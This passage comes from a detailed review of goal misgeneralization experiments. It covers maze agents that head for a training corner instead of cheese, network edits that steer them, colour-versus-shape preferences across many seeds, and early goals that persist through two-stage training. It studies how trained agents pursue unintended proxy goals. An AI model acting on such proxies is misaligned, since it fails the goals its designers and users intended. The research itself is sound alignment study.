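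Langosco and colleagues adapted the idea to Procgen's Maze. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and the level ends with a reward of 10 when it reaches the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In the ordinary game, the cheese can be anywhere. The researchers put it in the top right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

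In this version, Langosco and colleagues made the object the intended goal and its place the proxy, the reverse of Hubinger's proposal. After the same kind of training, an agent that always goes to the old place would have passed his test and failed theirs. The result is also close to the trivial case he had in mind, since the cheese and the corner were equally constant during training.

### Moving the cheese within the corner

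In the second, more informative maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the top right corner. The region ranged from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 squares, on a 25 by 25 grid. They then tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues call somewhat surprising.

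In a 5 by 5 region, the cheese can be in up to 25 places (fewer because some squares are walls). The corner square was therefore no longer a constant feature of training, though the cheese still was. According to the invariance claim, the agent should have dropped the corner as a goal, but it kept both the corner and the cheese.

How much this counts against the claim depends on how one describes the location. The exact square varied, but the cheese was always in the corner region. A mouse that headed for that region and only then looked for the cheese would have collected all of it, though it would have wasted a few steps in some mazes. Training rarely penalized heading for the corner for most of the journey, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually separated only near the end. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that agents settle on the one feature that marks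 the reward exactly, but weaker evidence against the looser claim that an agent may keep any regularity that held throughout training.

The DeepMind CoinRun agents trained with a similar range of reward positions. Their coins could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and 5 squares out of 25 is also 20% of the maze's width. Yet those agents went for coins anywhere in the level, while the maze agents went for cheese outside the training area only some of the time. The training method and the network's memory may account for some of the difference. The layouts of the games also differ. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of a level is roughly on the way to the end, so an agent can head for both. In a maze, the paths to the cheese and the corner can split at a fork, where the mouse has to choose between them.

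Simplicity alone doesn't explain the difference between the games. adamShimi, commenting on the 2021 version of the experiments, had pointed out that finding the corner of a maze is a good deal more complicated than always moving right. He wondered whether a proxy with less of an advantage in simplicity would take fewer well-chosen levels to correct. If anything, the maze proxy turned out to be the more stubborn of the two. But the two sweeps changed different things. In the CoinRun sweep, a few training levels had the coin anywhere at all, as in the test, whereas no maze in this sweep had cheese outside the region. (A 2025 gridworld version of the corner maze did vary the share of such exceptional levels.)

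The test scores could have risen without any change in the agents' goal, because a mouse that always went to the region and then searched it would find more of the test cheese as the region grew. A region of 15 by 15 covers 225 of the grid's 625 squares, or 36%. To find out what the agents were pursuing, researchers needed mazes in which the cheese and the corner lay in different directions.

### Mazes that force a choice

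Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made this comparison with agents that Langosco's group had already trained. They focused on the agent trained with cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The agent sees the whole maze at every step.

They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and looked for what they call a decision square, the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no such fork, and the agent's behavior doesn't show which of the two it is seeking. They dropped those mazes, along with any that had the cheese in the training region. This left 5,239, so nearly half of the mazes could not be used to tell a cheese-seeker from a corner-seeker outside the training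 region.

In the remaining mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. This agent therefore does not ignore the cheese, contrary to the usual summary of the corner experiment. In an earlier post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found a rate of 69.1% in a separate sample.

The summary does fit the agents trained with the smallest regions. Mini and colleagues report that the agents trained with 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares, so they excluded these agents from the analysis. This makes sense for the 2 by 2 region, where the cheese was never more than one square from the corner in any direction. They could analyze the choices of all the agents trained with regions of 3 by 3 or larger. Very little variation in the cheese's position was therefore enough to produce some attraction to distant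 cheese, although agents trained with much larger regions still relied on location.

The training mazes may have varied more than the size of the region suggests. Mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25. In the smallest ones, a 5 by 5 region would cover the whole maze, so the mouse presumably trained on some levels with cheese close to its starting point. If so, it learned to fetch cheese from anywhere in a small maze without learning to do so reliably in a large one.

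To find out what influenced the choice, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, in this case the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. Three measurements were enough to predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes held back from the fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so the regression removed more than a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater:

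- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The first made the most difference. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In all 13 agents that the researchers analyzed, with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, cheese attracted the mouse less the further it was from the corner and the more steps it was from the fork.

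The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the strangest of the three, because the mouse can't walk through walls. An agent that only maximized discounted reward would be affected by the number of steps, and cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. Turner and colleagues predicted before the project began that visual closeness would matter even after controlling for the number of steps. But the two distances from the fork tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Peli Grietzer's follow-up analysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), found strong evidence for the number of steps and for the distance from cheese to corner, but only weak evidence for visual closeness. A fourth factor from the original post, the distance from the fork to the corner, turned out to be a statistical artifact.

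In some mazes, the mouse also went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and in one example it stopped short of the corner. Turner and colleagues say they first dismissed such cases as exceptions, because they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, but later decided that this was a mistake.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional network converts the picture into a stack of grids called channels. Each place in a grid holds a number, its activation. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in this layer whose activations followed it. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

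A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

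A second measure gave a less clear result. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the swaps changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was not. Swapping 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.60% and 0.54% in the same two cases. The cheese channels respond more to the cheese's location than the random ones, but the gap is smaller than expected if they carried only that information. The average includes long corridors where the mouse has only one sensible move, which probably dilutes the effect. The figures for the fork are more relevant to the question of goals.

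The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value (+5.5), as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best when the spot was near the route from the starting square to the top right corner. When it failed, the mouse tended to go to the top right instead.

To measure this, they took the direct route to a target square and multiplied together the probabilities p that the policy gave to each of its t steps. They then took the t-th root, so that long and short routes could be compared:

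P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13 by 13 mazes with the real cheese removed, the mouse's average probability of taking each correct step toward the target square was 0.647 after the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 after a smaller edit to all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a 10-step route without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), although it could still arrive after correcting a mistake. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

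Another edit made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The researchers recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with it absent, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector at every later step, the mouse generally headed for the top right instead. Adding the vector had no effect. Subtraction most likely removes information about the cheese that the rest of the network would otherwise receive. Adding the vector would then make no difference because that information is already present. In many mazes the edited mouse behaved just as it did with no cheese there, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. This isn't the whole explanation, since in a few mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behavior.

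A reader of the post by Turner and colleagues objected to calling channel 55 part of the agent's "motivation", saying it seemed at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese was. Turner and colleagues replied that motivations are made of simple operations like this one, and that any part of the network that draws the mouse towards the cheese is part of its motivation. They added that channels 42 and 88 also encode the cheese's position but seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions. The objection has some force, because an agent that wanted the cheese for any reason would need to know where it was. The edits do show that the policy uses this information to choose where to go, which no one has shown for the coin in CoinRun.

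The maze experiments also help answer Jacob Hilton's question about CoinRun, whether the network fails to recognize a misplaced coin or recognizes it but makes little use of it. In the maze network, channel 55 registered the cheese everywhere the researchers placed it. But when they copied in activations from another maze, the mouse went to that maze's cheese location if it was near the corner and ignored it if it was far away. In these examples, at least, the network had detected the distant cheese, but its later layers gave it less weight.

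The corner seems to influence the policy separately from the cheese. Mini and colleagues altered mazes so that a path reached further into the top right, and recorded the difference in activations. Adding that difference made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the corner difference did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

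### Watching for detours

Mazes with forks are a simple case of a more general test that came up in the discussion of David Udell's *team shard status report*. Udell belonged to the group that later studied the maze network. According to the post, an agent trained to get coins might value only the coins, or it might instead value a few of the things that went with them in training, or it might value all of those things.

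The test places the agent in a new maze where several constant features of training, such as the cheese and the corner, are in different places, so that going to one means a detour from another. The experimenter then moves one of them closer or further away and watches whether the agent changes course. An agent that gives up progress towards the corner to fetch cheese must be attracted to cheese to some extent. An agent that never makes even a short detour for an object gives no sign of valuing it. Varying the distances also shows how strong each attraction is, which a single choice can't show. The method assumes that the agent is able to make the detour, so an agent that lacks the skill could appear not to value the object.

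The maze forces a starker choice than the general test, because the level ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so it can't go on to the corner. Turner and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse leaves its route to the top right corner and walks four squares to the cheese, and another where it won't walk two squares to reach it. The cheese in the second maze is further from the top right corner.

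This is hard to explain if the agent puts a fixed value on each goal and weighs the two by distance. Suppose it values the cheese at V and the corner at W, and discounts both by the training factor of 0.999 per step. At a fork a steps from the cheese and b steps from the corner, it should choose the cheese when

V × 0.999^a > W × 0.999^b.

Moving the cheese 20 steps further away lowers the left side by only about 2% (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98), so the distance would rarely matter unless the two values were almost equal. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner is not in the formula, yet it was the best predictor of what the mouse did. This suggests that the cheese's attraction depends on its location as well as on how far the mouse has to walk.

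One pair of mazes is weak evidence by itself, especially as the researchers picked it to illustrate the point. The regressions on thousands of mazes agree with it and are better evidence, but those mazes differed in many ways at once. For a cleaner test of the effect of walking distance, the researchers changed the walls of one maze to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese.

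### One wrong goal or several

Langosco and colleagues say their maze agent learned to go to the upper right corner, while Mini and colleagues say theirs pursues several goals and the situation determines which one prevails. The second description comes from shard theory, a hypothesis of Turner's group that training produces a collection of goals, each of which becomes active in situations like those where it once led to reward.

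The two groups were partly describing different agents. When the cheese was always in the corner square or next to it, "go to the corner" predicts the mouse's behavior well, and there is little reason to add a second goal. The agent trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region went to the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner, so neither goal alone explains its behavior. Its choices were also too predictable to be random. Edits to the network could weaken the cheese's influence without stopping the mouse from reaching the top right, which is hard to explain if the agent had only a cheese goal and failed at it in the other 28.6%.

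Turner's side drew a stronger conclusion in the comments under the post. Going to the 5 by 5 region does not maximize reward in training, since the mouse still has to find the cheese there. If training produced reward-maximizing goals, they argue, this agent would always go to the cheese. They think the result refutes extreme versions of the view that training strongly selects for such goals. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such an extreme view.

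The argument leaves out the combined policy, in which the mouse goes towards the region and then to the cheese. That policy gets nearly full reward in training, and the trained agent did reach the cheese whenever it was inside the region. The result therefore shows that an agent can do well throughout training by using two features together, neither of which has to be a complete goal. It is not evidence that goals that lose much reward can survive training. The theory deserves some credit for predicting in advance that visual closeness would matter, though that effect has the weakest statistical support.

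Some of the evidence suggests that the mouse goes towards the top right by default, unless the cheese is near enough, or near enough to its usual place, to divert it. This is simpler than two competing goals, which should make the mouse more likely to choose the corner when the corner is close. But the distance from the fork to the corner predicted almost nothing. Used alone, the number of steps to the top right square gave 70.9% accuracy, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Nearly all the predictive power came from the cheese's position. The mouse also tended to go to the top right when an edit failed, which fits this explanation.

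The disagreement is partly about words, because "several goals" can include a default with exceptions. But the two descriptions make different predictions. If the far end of the maze is moved closer while the cheese and the fork stay in place, a mouse with two rival goals should be drawn away from the cheese, while a mouse with a default should behave about the same. Mini and colleagues ran a similar test. They opened a path further into the top right and found that this made the corner more attractive, which favors rival goals. But the new path changed how far into the corner the mouse could get, not just how long the walk was. They also had only one trained agent for each region size, so another agent with the same training might balance cheese and corner differently.

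## Yellow lines and yellow gems: choosing between colour and shape

In CoinRun and the corner maze, one constant feature was an object and the other was a place or a direction, so the two were never equally easy to pursue. Langosco and colleagues removed this difference in a second maze experiment, where the reward in every training level was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. Its colour and shape were both constant. An agent seeking yellow things would have taken the same route as an agent seeking lines, so a preference for colour or shape had to come from how the network processed the picture.

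Each test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in random places, and no yellow line. The agent took the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which exclude those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They consider the original result relatively weak for this reason.

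A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. It would take the gem in

0.8 × 0.5 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.65

of the mazes. The reported 89% is well above that, so visibility does not explain the whole preference. But an agent that ignored red lines completely, and reached the gem half the time when it couldn't see it, would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The 2022 figure therefore can't distinguish an agent that preferred yellow to red from one that did not register the red line at all.

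### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove these flaws. Every maze is 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that stay visible in the small image. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train 1,012 agents, in five batches of 100 and one of 512. Within a batch, the agents differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and its training levels.

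The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022. They then tested every agent on 1,000 new levels for each pair of objects, measuring capability and preference separately. Capability was the average number of steps the agent took to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first.

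As in CoinRun, an invisible object provided a baseline for accidental contact. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat a score of 80% as a full preference.

An agent that reaches each object first in half the levels, taking 4 steps on average, is competent and has no overall preference. If an agent has the same split but takes 90 steps, it is probably lost. With 1,000 levels per test, the standard error of a preference score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so large gaps between agents reflect real differences in what they learned.

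### What the agents see in each colour channel

The first batch of 100 agents trained on yellow lines against textured backgrounds. Most competently chose the yellow gem over the red line, and several had no preference. Then Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the same agents a green line instead of a red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply valued colour above shape, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

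The proposed explanation starts from how a computer stores an image. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is stored as a combination of full red and full green. The table shows what each object looks like in each channel on a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
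| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward favoured none of these. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. A green line looks the same to it as the yellow line did in training.

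The colours of the textures in the first batch were unevenly spread over the channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines had given such different results. When they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also made these agents choose between a red line and a green line. About equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if the agents used both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The researchers had expected a closer fit. One exception ranked the green line first, the red line second and the gem last, and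 they suggest that this agent may have learned the shape as well as favouring green.

They attribute the apparent preference for shape to an arbitrary choice of channel. This seems right about which objects an agent can see, but it may leave out a role for shape. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright and differ only in outline. An agent that relies on that channel and reliably takes the line must be responding to its shape, or to something that goes with shape, such as the number of bright pixels. The same agent would appear to prefer shape when the line is green but colour when it is red.

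Another batch fits the explanation less well. These 100 agents trained on a red line against black. The line is visible only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. In the test, the agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training line in the red channel, yet about half of the agents went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

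In other tests of the same batch, some agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which is more often than accidental contact should produce. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents may have been avoiding the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall. A yellow line also appears in the green channel, so the same avoidance could have driven some agents to the red gem. If this guess is right, an agent's choice can depend on signals the rewarded object lacked in training, as well as on those it had.

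### Intended by whom?

Langosco and colleagues call the 2022 result goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". This condition is necessary because nothing in training marked colour or shape, rather than the other, as the goal.

Suppose one designer wanted a trained agent to collect lines and another wanted the same agent to collect yellow things. If the agent ended at the red line in every test where it didn't take the gem, the first designer would count 89% of the tests as failures and the second would count 11%. These rates average 50%, as they would for any other split. In this sense, the claim that agents keep spurious constants as readily as intended ones is true by construction. Swapping the labels "intended" and "spurious" doesn't change the training, so it can't change what the agent learns.

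But the claim is false if it means that each feature is equally likely to be kept. The 2022 agent strongly favoured the gem, so a designer who wanted lines would have been wrong to expect success half the time. The outcome depends on whether the network readily picks up the feature the designer wants. The accidental feature may often be easier to detect, as with the cows and their pasture.

The agents also had options the designers didn't have in mind. In training, the reward was always bright in both the red and green channels, though people looking at the screen would be unlikely to list these as features. An agent that keeps one of them as its goal hasn't chosen between colour and shape as a person would understand that choice.

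### A shared bias or a different goal for each seed

If most training runs favour the same feature, the bias is systematic, and a designer who has tested a few agents can predict what the next one will do. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) report such a bias in image classifiers. They trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label perfectly, then tested them on pictures that combined these features in new ways. Three quite different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and the ranking of features changed little over 10 random starting points. When colour no longer predicted the label in training, the networks relied on size instead.

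Scimeca and colleagues explain this by simplicity. A rule based on colour has a short description, and far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. This would also explain the yellow gem result, but networks do not always favour colour. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a strong bias towards shape in image networks, including 15 that differed only in their seed and had nearly identical accuracy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally outweighed colour in maze agents too. A bias can evidently hold for every seed in one setting and reverse in another, so designers can rely on it only in set-ups close to the one where they measured it.

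*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the strength of the shape bias in networks that learn from single examples varies greatly with their starting weights.

When the preferred feature changes with the random seed, a designer can at best predict what share of agents will pursue each goal. Testing one agent shows what that agent does, but retraining it with the same code and a new seed may produce an agent that behaves differently. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the theory of training, calls this kind of sensitivity to training details "path dependence".

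The first batch of maze agents shows how easily an experimenter could mistake one situation for the other. Nearly all the agents that had a preference between a red line and a yellow gem chose the same object, which looks like a systematic bias, but the same 100 agents disagreed when the line was green. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents consistently chose the gem across several seeds. That may well be right, but agreement on one pair of objects doesn't show that the agents had learned the same goal.

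Rare exceptions are even harder to anticipate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a batch of 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others had no preference for the white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. The researchers were searching a large set of results for oddities, so finding some is not surprising. The true frequency is also hard to estimate from a single case among 512, and could be as high as about 1%. Still, someone who had trained only 20 agents would probably not have seen such a case.

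An individual agent may also lack a fixed preference. Dorn et al. (2023) found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment with several possible goals generally pursued a mixture of them. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment. Some of the maze agents that split evenly between line and gem could also be switching goals in this way. An agent would score 50% over 1,000 levels if it chose at random, but also if it followed a consistent rule that favours the line in half of the mazes.

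Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that these tiny mazes may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything general about shape. Larger networks also vary between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. This is not goal misgeneralization, because admitting failure is a habit and not a goal, but it shows that behaviour the reward doesn't measure can vary widely between training runs even when performance on the rewarded task varies much less.

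Feng and colleagues also tested a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompts determined whether the model should use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. They then trained models to use the phrase after one marker in the prompt and omit it after another. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly halfway through the reinforcement learning, and 19 still did at the end. A comparable change to the maze would be to train agents on lines of many colours, so that shape still predicted the reward but colour did not. Neither maze study did this, so neither tested the invariance claim's prediction that agents would then follow shape.

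## Mazes trained in two stages: early goals that remain

In May 2026, Brown and Young came closer to that test. They changed the rewarded object partway through training, so an agent might learn to find red diamonds and then, with the same network, red crosses. The rewarded object was red in both stages, but its shape changed. If agents keep only what stayed constant, this agent should end up seeking red objects, with no lasting preference for diamonds.

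### Twelve objects and 276 choices

The mazes are 8 by 8 grids. Each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, and the generator discards any maze with a free square that the agent can't reach. It then puts the agent and one object on random free squares. The agent sees the maze as a 128 by 128 pixel image and learns by PPO, like the earlier maze agents. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) make 12 possible objects.

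Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young trained 12 agents for one stage (one agent per object) and 96 for two stages. They trained another 190 with a distractor, a second object in the maze that gave no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

The tests added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that no agent had seen in training. This gave 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs. Each test put one pair of objects in the maze, and the researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object or neither.

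For each agent, they then gave every object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. The chance that the agent picks object A over object B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An agent chooses an object over one scored 200 points lower about 76% of the time. Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither object to zero. Most objects scored below zero, so the agents usually didn't go to them.

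A single score per object can't describe an agent with circular preferences, such as one that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. To check for consistency, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list one circular preference among their 512 agents, but it was so slight that they attributed it to chance.

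By contrast, Dorn et al. often could not explain why their agents chose one goal over another. The two results are compatible because an Elo score describes average behaviour, not the choice in a single maze.

### What the second stage left in place

One of the two-stage agents learned to find blue diamonds in the first stage and red crosses in the second. After training, it sought crosses but also kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses did not have these preferences.

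The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. Brown and Young compared agents rewarded for a feature only in the first stage with agents whose training was the same except that another feature took its place. The first group valued the original feature much more. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects, as one would expect if later goals add to earlier ones instead of replacing them.

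Without a distractor, the second stage did not penalize the agent for keeping its first goal. The mazes in that stage contained only the new object, so an agent that still sought blue diamonds never lost reward by going to one.

Rewarding the same feature in both stages made agents value it more and learn less about the feature introduced in the second stage. An agent that first learned to find red objects of another shape came to value red more after training on red crosses, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

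The training curves suggest why agents keep their early goals. In many runs, the average reward dropped when the object changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it didn't drop, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red will find red crosses from the start of the second stage. Few of its actions then turn out better than expected, so training changes the agent little.

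Brown and Young compare this to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added later. Blocking also makes the order of the stages matter. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order often changed the final preferences considerably, and the preference for the unshared feature tended to be weaker if that feature came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects shared nothing.

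### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers (the latent variables), as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. It then simulates how training would change those numbers.

The first step turns the numbers into a value for each object. Let φ be a list of ten zeros and ones that marks an object's colour and shape, and let w be the list of latent variables. The object's value is

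v = φ · S w.

The table of weights S, which Brown and Young call the saliency matrix, controls how fast each feature gains value and whether training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. In the fitted matrix, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, and training on rings raises the value of hollow diamonds, so the network seems to treat some shapes as similar.

The second step turns values into choices. When objects A and B are both in the maze, the predicted probability of going to A is

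P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object.

The third step simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the rewarded object a more likely choice, with a bonus of weight τ for keeping the choice somewhat unpredictable. Because of this bonus, the adjustment stops when the rewarded object's value reaches 1/τ. The second stage starts from the values reached at the end of the first.

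Finally, Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to the observed choices, a total of 57 numbers that every agent shares. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value of a rewarded object stops rising at about 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent goes to the object about 81% of the time when nothing else is there.

### An example with a shared colour

Suppose that every feature starts at zero and gains value at the same rate, that no feature affects another, and that training stops when the values of the rewarded object's features add up to 1.2. If an agent first trains on red diamonds, red and diamond each end that stage at 0.6.

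The agent then trains on red crosses. A red cross already has a value of 0.6 because it is red, so it needs only another 0.6. Red and cross each gain half of this, bringing red to 0.9 and cross to 0.3. Diamond stays at 0.6 because no diamonds appear in this stage.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Red crosses only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
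| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both objects mixed in one stage | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Now put the agent from the third row in a maze with a blue diamond and a blue cross, where blue has a value of zero. It goes to the diamond with probability

e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.44

and to the cross with probability 0.32, although its most recent training rewarded crosses. If the first stage had used blue diamonds instead, a red cross would have started the second stage at zero. All four features would have ended at 0.6, whichever object came first. This matches the finding that order made little difference when the objects shared nothing.

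The effect is no smaller with Brown and Young's fitted values than with the round numbers. Using the fitted values, training on red diamonds and then red crosses gives about 1.15 for red, 0.71 for diamond and 0.28 for cross. Training on red crosses alone would give the cross about 1.63.

### How good the predictions are

In the hardest tests, Brown and Young used the method to predict the results of kinds of training it had not been fitted to. In one, they fitted it only to one-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage agents. In the other, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and observed probabilities, where zero is a perfect prediction.

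| Method | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Compared with an uninformed guess, the method reduces error by about half in the first test and by 58% in the second. The first result is more impressive because no agent trained in one stage could have shown an old goal surviving a new one. That result suggests that persistence and blocking follow from how agents learn a single goal, without any extra mechanism for two goals.

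Leaving out the first stage raises the error much more than ignoring the order does. When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the agents, ignoring the order barely changed the error (0.153 against 0.151). They conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation in preferences.

The method picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties in the data used to fit it. This falls to 79.03% without the runs that reached neither object, probably because more of the objects that agents seldom pursued then count as clear preferences.

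Some of the remaining error comes from treating an object's value as the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its shape. Scores fitted directly to each agent had an error of 0.125 when they had to be sums of this kind, and 0.092 when every object had its own score. An agent's preference for red crosses is therefore not just the sum of its preferences for red and for crosses.

Brown and Young list further limits. They used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Since a new seed alone could reverse a preference in the 2023 colour and shape experiments, the result for any one of Brown and Young's agents may be partly due to luck. The averages over many training histories are more reliable.

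### What this does to the invariance claim

The shared feature grew stronger, which supports the invariance claim. At least in the simplified example, red gains because the shape paired with it changes. A second stage with more red diamonds would leave red at 0.6, so more training on red is not enough to explain the gain.

By the same arithmetic, the claim is a matter of degree. If a single stage mixes red objects of k shapes in equal numbers, red ends at 1.2 × k/(k + 1) and each shape at 1.2/(k + 1). With 20 shapes, that is about 1.14 for red and 0.06 for each shape, so the agent would seek red things almost exclusively, as the claim predicts. With two shapes, it would still value each shape considerably. Brown and Young had only four shapes to train with, so this is an extrapolation from their method, not something they observed.

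Agents kept some features from the first stage, which counts against the strict form of the claim, that agents drop any feature that did not stay constant. For example, the agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still sought blue things, although blue went with every reward in the first stage and none in the second.

The agent never met a blue thing in the second stage, so it never learned that blue things had stopped giving reward. This is a fair defense of the invariance claim, but it implies that change alone does not remove a goal. The argument for the claim depends on agents losing reward when they follow an unreliable feature, and this agent lost none. The result still allows a narrower claim, that agents tend to drop features when pursuing them loses reward during training.

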